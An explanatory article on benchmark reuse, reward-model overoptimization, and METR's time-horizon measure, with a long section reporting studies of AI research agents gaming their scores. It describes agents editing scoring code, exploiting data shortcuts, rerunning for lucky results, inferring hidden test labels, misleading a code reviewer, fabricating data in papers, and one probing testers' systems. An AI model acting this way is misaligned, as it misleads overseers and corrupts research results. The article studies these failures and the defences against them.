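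They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it earns more proxy reward. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

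R is the gold reward relative to the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, including its size and how much data it was trained on. The distance d measures how far optimization has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of answers after and before optimization. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms.

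With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-*n* peaks at d = 2, where the answer with the highest proxy score is picked from about 150. The gold reward returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers, where picking the answer with the highest proxy score is no better than taking the first one the model writes. The reward declines more gently in the reinforcement learning formula because the penalty grows with the logarithm of d.

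Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data made the fall smaller. The researchers attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones. Their results depend on using a model in place of human raters, though, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

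*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. It measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons collected as human feedback and K is the KL divergence, or d². Optimizing harder helps until K reaches about log M, and after that only more data can raise the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the results. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to using noisy evidence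 to choose among random draws from a bell curve, which is essentially the problem of the hundred variants.

Further optimization can be useless or harmful, depending on how large the proxy's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that harm is more likely when very large errors are not too rare. On a benchmark, luck usually adds only a few points, but a grader bug that lets a model pass every task could add fifty.

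Such a curve is hard to draw for an ordinary benchmark. Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward started to fall only because they had built the gold standard themselves. A developer who optimizes for SWE-bench usually sees only the rising proxy score.

### Why benchmarks have survived reuse

By this reasoning, ImageNet scores should have been seriously unreliable by 2019. Researchers had competed for almost a decade to label its photographs correctly, often adjusting their models using the same test images. In theory, if researchers choose *k* models in advance, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log *k* to keep all the scores accurate. If they choose each model in response to earlier scores, it may have to grow in proportion to √*k*. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles the first requirement but multiplies the second by ten.

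Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the ImageNet test set. They collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, had paid workers check them under nearly the same instructions, and ran existing models on 10,000 of them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, equivalent to about five years of progress.

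But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model on the original test came third on the new one, and its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the gap between the two grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Later models generally lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had mostly been fitting their models to quirks of the old images.

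Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were probably a little harder. When they instead used the images that workers most often picked as good examples, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out that overfitting had lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Even so, their results are good evidence that the progress on ImageNet was real, although the scores depended heavily on how people chose the images.

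Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The final rankings used data on which each competitor's model was tested only once. As with ImageNet, they found little sign that competitors had severely overfitted to the public rankings.

One likely reason is that researchers don't react to every small change in a score. Blum and Hardt showed in 2015 that a leaderboard can remain reliable through very many submissions if it announces a new score only when someone clearly beats the record. Ignoring small differences has much the same effect. Similar models also help, as in the example with shared tasks.

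Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the broader case for benchmarks in his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay of the same name for the institute, he accepts the usual complaints about gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, but calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock them away, and the field advanced anyway. Hardt argues that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, because rankings often carry over to new data and scores do not. As evidence, he cites ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

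Hardt doesn't think this record guarantees that language-model benchmarks will work as well. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of today's benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Contamination can put a weaker model ahead of a better one. He suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them, which would reduce this advantage. Companies also now combine many tests into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. His defence of benchmarks therefore best supports the older practice of training different models on the same data and testing them on one task.

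### Agents with many attempts

An AI agent that runs its own experiments can try far more variants than a person, although the number of attempts may not be the main danger. In the earlier example, going from 100 variants to 10,000 raised the error only from 4.5 to 6.9 points. On a small test, the same number of attempts could raise it much more. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run machine-learning competitions, reports that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC Prize tasks by 2024. If all the entries had been independent, with a true pass rate of 50%, the best would have scored about 19 points too high. This is only a rough guide to the risk, because real entries differ in quality and share many errors. The organisers acknowledged the risk.

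Agents may also respond to differences that a person would ignore. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32. The agent could change which tasks it used and how it calculated the prediction. After each attempt it saw its average error on six models, which fell from 2.43 points to 0.01 over 34 attempts. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Overfitting was easy with only six models, but the search would have looked almost perfect to anyone who saw only the error on those six.

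More detailed feedback can weaken the protection that Blum and Hardt described. A model that doesn't set an overall record may still be the best at mathematics, or the best for someone who cares about both mathematics and safety, and each of these results gives a developer something to react to. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the √*k* level.

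Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of simple programs that sent each question to one of two existing models, then combined the most promising programs. When it learned only of new overall records, it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. When it could also see results for each task, this happened in 95%. The attacker was trying to exploit the benchmark, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary development produces the same result, which they leave open.

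The most direct evidence on research agents is more reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude develop models for eight datasets, using a validation set to measure progress. They then reduced each agent's strategy to a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens and gave it to a new agent without access to the validation set, which largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation set, so the gains probably came from sound choices about design and training. Agents also did as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best.

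The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new best, its validation result was more than 10% better than its result on held-out data. Those extra gains disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. Used to check for overfitting, this reproduction test caught every inflated result and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others.

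## How automated research agents game the measures they are given

Bertran and colleagues' agents inflated their scores by fitting the data they could see. Agents can also raise a score without improving the model at all, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do.

An automated research agent is usually a language model that can write and run code, working towards a number that a person has chosen. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, gets a score and uses it to decide what to try next. An agent can go through many rounds of this with nobody watching, and the score can part from the aim at several points:

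- The agent repeats an experiment, or tries many versions, and reports only the luckiest result.
- Test data leaks into training.
- The data contains a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in this dataset and nowhere else.
- The agent can edit the scoring code, and so change the number without changing the model.

Whether such behaviour counts as cheating depends on the definition. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement", regardless of what the model understood about the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on the rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden in order to reach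 the goal by an unintended route. Under AISI's definition, an agent that tries and fails to attack the testers' server has cheated, even though its score is still valid. Submitting the same model twenty times and keeping the best result inflates the agent's score but may not break any stated rule.

CAISI found mostly low rates of successful cheating. In its logs, agents passed at least 0.2% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified by disabling checks. On an internal security benchmark, agents cheated successfully in 4.8% of attempts by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about. Hamin and Edelman note that loopholes penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions, so even a low rate can be unfair.

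### Changing the scoring code

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three ordinary machine-learning jobs: predicting credit risk, labelling small photographs and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each agent worked in a folder containing the training code, the data and the script that calculated the score. It could edit any of these, and its prompt did not suggest tampering.

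Agents changed the scoring code in half of the runs and never opened the test data during training. The changes no longer affected the score when Atinafu and Cohen calculated it with an untouched copy of the code outside the agents' folder, but this protection made the median run about 25% to 31% longer. Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks, and stopping all of them required both protecting the scoring code and blocking access to the test data, because neither measure covered the other weakness.

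The 50% figure is a poor guide to what current agents do. Atinafu and Cohen used two small open models and counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. They also ran two kinds of agent equally often. The rate was exactly half for both models, as it would be if one kind of agent edited the script every time and the other never did.

Larger benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. Typically, the agent and the grader shared an environment, the answers came with the test, or the grader relied on output the agent could alter.

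These results come from an auditor looking for flaws, so they don't show how often a model exploits them in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, alternating between attacks and fixes. On four benchmarks, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of them had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. The researchers had chosen four without fatal design flaws, so the other benchmarks may need more than patching.

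### Shortcuts in the data

Protecting the grader doesn't help when the problem is in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks, each with a planted shortcut. In each task, an agent predicts a target from a table of 50 numerical features and sees its score on a public test set. A second test set, hidden from the agent, lacks the shortcut.

In one task, the rows come from a limited number of sources, such as users or devices, and each row carries its source's identifier. The target is

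y = β·x + b + noise

where x stands for the features and b is a fixed amount that belongs to the source. The features say nothing about b, but the same sources appear in the training data and the public test. A model can therefore work out b for each source from the training rows and score very well. On the hidden test the sources are new, and all of that advantage disappears.

In another task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data with identical targets, so copying a target works better than predicting it. In the last task, every label is a coin flip, so no honest method can do better than 50% except by chance.

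Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. In half of the runs, the prompt asked only for the best score, while in the rest it also warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. Two AI judges decided whether each final solution relied on a shortcut.

| Agent | All runs | Score only | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
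| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in over half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

Using the source identifiers was defensible in the score-only runs, because a shop predicting what its existing customers will spend should use each customer's history, and the prompt did not say that the model would have to work for new customers. The rule removed that defence but lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points, with most of the fall coming from GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate (55.6% without the request, 56.3% with it).

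The agents usually showed signs of knowing they were gaming the measure. In runs that both judges labeled as gaming, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time.

The judges counted only 16.3% of runs on the coin-flip task as gaming, compared with 82.5% on the task with overlapping sources. Agents often read the test labels on the coin-flip task, but the judges did not count this unless it affected the final solution, so forbidden behaviour was more common than false results.

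Warnings did little in METR's tests either. Rogero reproduces results from 2025 in which a model gamed a task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 70% when told not to "reward hack". When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. These round figures suggest few runs per prompt, but they give no reason to rely on a prompt to prevent gaming.

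### Systems that write whole papers

Some agents write up their results as a scientific paper, so they also choose what to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that could not be in any training data. The system sees a row of coloured shapes and has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it.

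To check whether the systems looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean that it had seen the labels. Neither system scored much higher. The researchers also did not find either system deliberately choosing a flattering metric, although the choice sometimes depended on the order in which the prompt listed the metrics.

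They did find selective reporting. Both systems used an internal score to decide which experiments to write up, and the developers had included test-set results in that score. The systems therefore favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak. Choosing the highest score is enough to cause this, so it does not require any intention to deceive.

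The systems also sometimes made up data or used only part of what they had received, without mentioning it in the paper. When they could pick four of twenty datasets to report on, they tended to choose the easier ones, where earlier methods had scored highly, or those at the top of the list.

### Performance gap recovered

Anthropic tested whether teams of Claude agents could find better ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

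The weak teacher labels examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. If it merely copies the teacher, it will be no better. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's own performance, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the teacher. A lucky one-point gain adds 0.05 to the PGR when the gap between baseline and ceiling is 20 points, but 0.2 when the gap is five.

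Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset about which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and scored 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, which could invent new methods and had far more working time, but the difference is still very large.

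The agents also gamed the measure in several ways, although Wen and colleagues had worked to make the datasets hard to game and had removed the test labels from the agents' workspaces:

- On the mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it no longer needed the teacher.
- On the coding dataset, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and read off the result. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models were more often right.
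- Agents trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- They worked out a few of the hidden test labels from the scores that the grading service returned.

None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to fix the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten for hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team caught and disqualified these entries, which protects the result against the tricks the team recognized. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, and the result of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

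Trying the methods on other kinds of data is a better test. Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods for the chat data to mathematics and code, adjusting their settings but not their design. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

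Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it gave an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's post describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' longer account identifies it as a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. If the longer account is right, the failure is only weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not get good enough signals out of the production model, but they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

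### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader job with stricter controls (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The agents had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

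The measure has the same form as PGR. For each benchmark, it is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each kind of behaviour and combined the results with a geometric mean, so an agent could not do well by concentrating on one test. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero.

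Other controls dealt with the tricks seen in April. Agents never saw the test examples. Before any method could run, another copy of Claude read its code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Agents also had to describe each method before seeing its result, so that they could not invent a justification afterwards.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains mostly held up on models up to 4.7 times as large and under Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour. But when agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so using several different measures at once seems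 to have mattered a good deal.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours those researchers covered. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

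The agents' methods may also have somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its whole margin of error on a test of that ability lay below the original model's, so a method that caused a small loss could pass. The version on Anthropic's blog describes the methods as "preserving capability", but the paper's wording, "largely preserving", is more accurate.

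After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39 (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind. In 26 cases, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

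The difference from BAITBENCH's 57.1% probably reflects opportunity more than honesty. Chen and colleagues' agents could not see the test data, and a monitor read their code first. The monitor may also have missed some cases, because it was the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most cases, since misbehaviour still tends to show up in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

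In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimizing for the score on Petri, the tool that had been an independent check on the smaller models, so the 65% is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to the ten behaviours they measured.

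### When there is nothing left to climb

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has examined three of its own runs in detail. Each used four to six Claude agents, which submitted results to a shared leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours. The team also copied agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were trying to achieve.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the transcripts showed that one agent had decided the hidden score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in a row.

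In another run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. With no higher score available, they devised harder tests of their own, used these to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor last. The team considers this by far the most successful of its three runs, and a repeat went roughly the same way.

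In the remaining task, agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post, which a language model scored. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had found that the judge's scores for the same text varied and kept resubmitting it. Instructions to do proper research did not stop them. One agent that restarted with a fresh memory went back to collecting data, until it lost first place on the leaderboard.

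Arcadia Impact argues that once the measure was saturated, the agents were free to pursue what the researcher actually wanted. That may be right, but a harder test is also much easier to invent for a backdoor than for a blog post, and three runs are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

### Whether more capable models game more

AISI tested five models on security tasks that require breaking into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. An AI monitor then searched the records for attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number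 of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Its figures for attempted cheating are minimums, because the monitor may have missed cases. AISI also reviews the records by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results.

Other studies disagree on whether more capable models game tests more. Hamin and Edelman cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, on which more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception, while in Cursor's comparison the exception was GPT models. On SpecBench, a test of long coding jobs, more capable models gamed the tests less. In BAITBENCH, Claude Opus gamed more than the smaller Sonnet, but Gemini Pro gamed slightly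 less than the smaller Flash, and both differences are within the margin of error.

We would expect mixed results if ability has two opposite effects. A better model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to look for a way round them, but it is also better at finding one. Which effect is stronger would depend on how hard the tasks are. Rogero reports some support for this from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began gaming harder versions. AISI saw the most extreme case on a task it had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert.

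There is better evidence that the methods of gaming are becoming more sophisticated. Rogero's examples range from simple programs that stumbled on a flaw in a game to the OpenAI agents that attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test. Gaming could therefore do more damage as models improve, even if it became no more frequent, because it would be harder to detect.

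### Hidden tests and records of the work

Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach, as Atinafu and Cohen did, takes little effort and is effective against changes to the scoring code. It does not guard against luck or shortcuts. To address those, researchers need data that the agent could not optimize against.

Hidden test data exposes gaming only if it lacks the flaw that agents exploit in the public data. In BAITBENCH, the gap between the public and hidden scores separated gaming from honest work well, because Prasad and colleagues had removed the shortcut from the hidden set. Wen and colleagues set aside mathematics problems from another source and harder code problems as a test, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. They recommend trying an agent's method on entirely new datasets, and letting agents work with several datasets from the start.

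Logs and code help reviewers catch faults that don't show in a final score or paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for the faults they had been studying. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require both logs and code for research by AI systems. This is a sensible minimum, but a reviewer who is wrong a quarter of the time will still miss many faults.

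An agent's own account is less reliable than a record of its actions. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted. Their private reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87% of cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40%. Penalizing a model during training for reasoning about cheating can make this worse. Rogero notes that models may learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

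Anthropic chose problems that could be scored with a number, but much alignment research can't be scored that way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if no agent games anything. Many of the tasks are vague and hard for people to check, so agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and everyone could end up wrongly confident that a new model is safe. Locking the grader wouldn't prevent this, because these tasks don't have one.

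## METR's time horizon and what it leaves out

METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, also depends on tasks that can be graded. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Most people can picture five hours of a programmer's work more easily than a score of 62% on a test.

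A scale based on human time also allows comparisons between models that no single test could cover. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had a benchmark both easy enough for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and ranked every task by how long it takes people.

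### How METR calculates a horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are fragments of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Of the rest, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of longer problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. One of the longest tasks in the 2025 paper, which Gary Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without counting any twice. Its human time in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

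To get these times, METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of how long their successful attempts took. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would make it two and a half. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and passes or fails each time. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success, P, on a task of length t:

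P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β ln t)))

α reflects the model's overall ability, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when α = β ln t, so the 50% horizon is exp(α/β). An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which requires α − β ln t = ln 4. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter by a factor of exp(ln 4/β).

With β = 0.86, this factor is exp(1.386/0.86), or about 5, which is roughly the ratio between the two horizons in the 2025 paper. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour. It would complete about 99% of one-minute tasks and 18% of thirty-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length would divide its odds of success by about 1.8.

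The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed two-hour task may therefore not help.

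### The limits that Thomas Kwa set out

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, published a note for METR about the limits of his own measure. He still believed the core results, but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not support.

A five-hour horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace. Readers most often misread it as the length of time the model can work alone, but a model that completes a task is usually much faster than a person.

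The measurements are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

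A time horizon is also specific to one kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so they leave out most of what people know about their own jobs. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks also don't include conversations with a manager or client, which makes very long horizons hard to interpret. For this reason, Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback or with no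 feedback at all.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can mark automatically, and METR's tasks are of this type. A model that has practised on thousands of similar problems may therefore do better on METR's suite than in ordinary work, even if it has never seen one of METR's tasks. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and keeping the tasks secret does not prevent it. Kwa says that to avoid any overestimate, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies have, "which is hard".

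Kwa also warns against using the 50% horizon to decide what to delegate. Some jobs are worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes do serious damage or are hard to spot. METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates this would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks kept even a perfect model at 98%, its measured 99% horizon would be zero. None of the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited would come close to the required fault rate.

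Nathan Witkin makes several of the same points more harshly in *Against the METR graph*. He notes that the original paper listed ways in which its tasks are easier than real ones, such as that they never involve other agents and that few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also calls the human sample small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether models will soon replace large numbers of workers. He is largely right about workers, since a time horizon doesn't measure how much of a job consists of tasks like those in the benchmark. But he also doubts that we can learn anything of substance from the benchmark, and the long-run trend is a good reason to disagree.

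### Why the trend is more reliable than any one horizon

Kwa stands by the estimate that the horizon doubles every six to seven months over the long run, and by the prediction that, if this trend continues, models will reach a month of human work (167 hours) around 2030. He considers both more important than the horizon of any particular model.

The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so a twofold error hardly changes the overall picture. If METR's human testers were all twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same, and the date at which models reached a given horizon would shift by only one doubling time. Witkin's complaint about the sample therefore weakens the individual horizons much more than the trend.

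A re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It accounted for factors METR had ignored, such as uncertainty in the human times and the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

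Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. People have timed few of the longest tasks, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. ErnestScribbler raises a similar worry, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

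METR's time horizon uses the time a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty for an AI model. Marcus considers that premise flawed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the companion post to the 2025 paper, reports that human time is "strongly predictive" of whether a model succeeds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems and found that this relationship holds over much of the range but not all of it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

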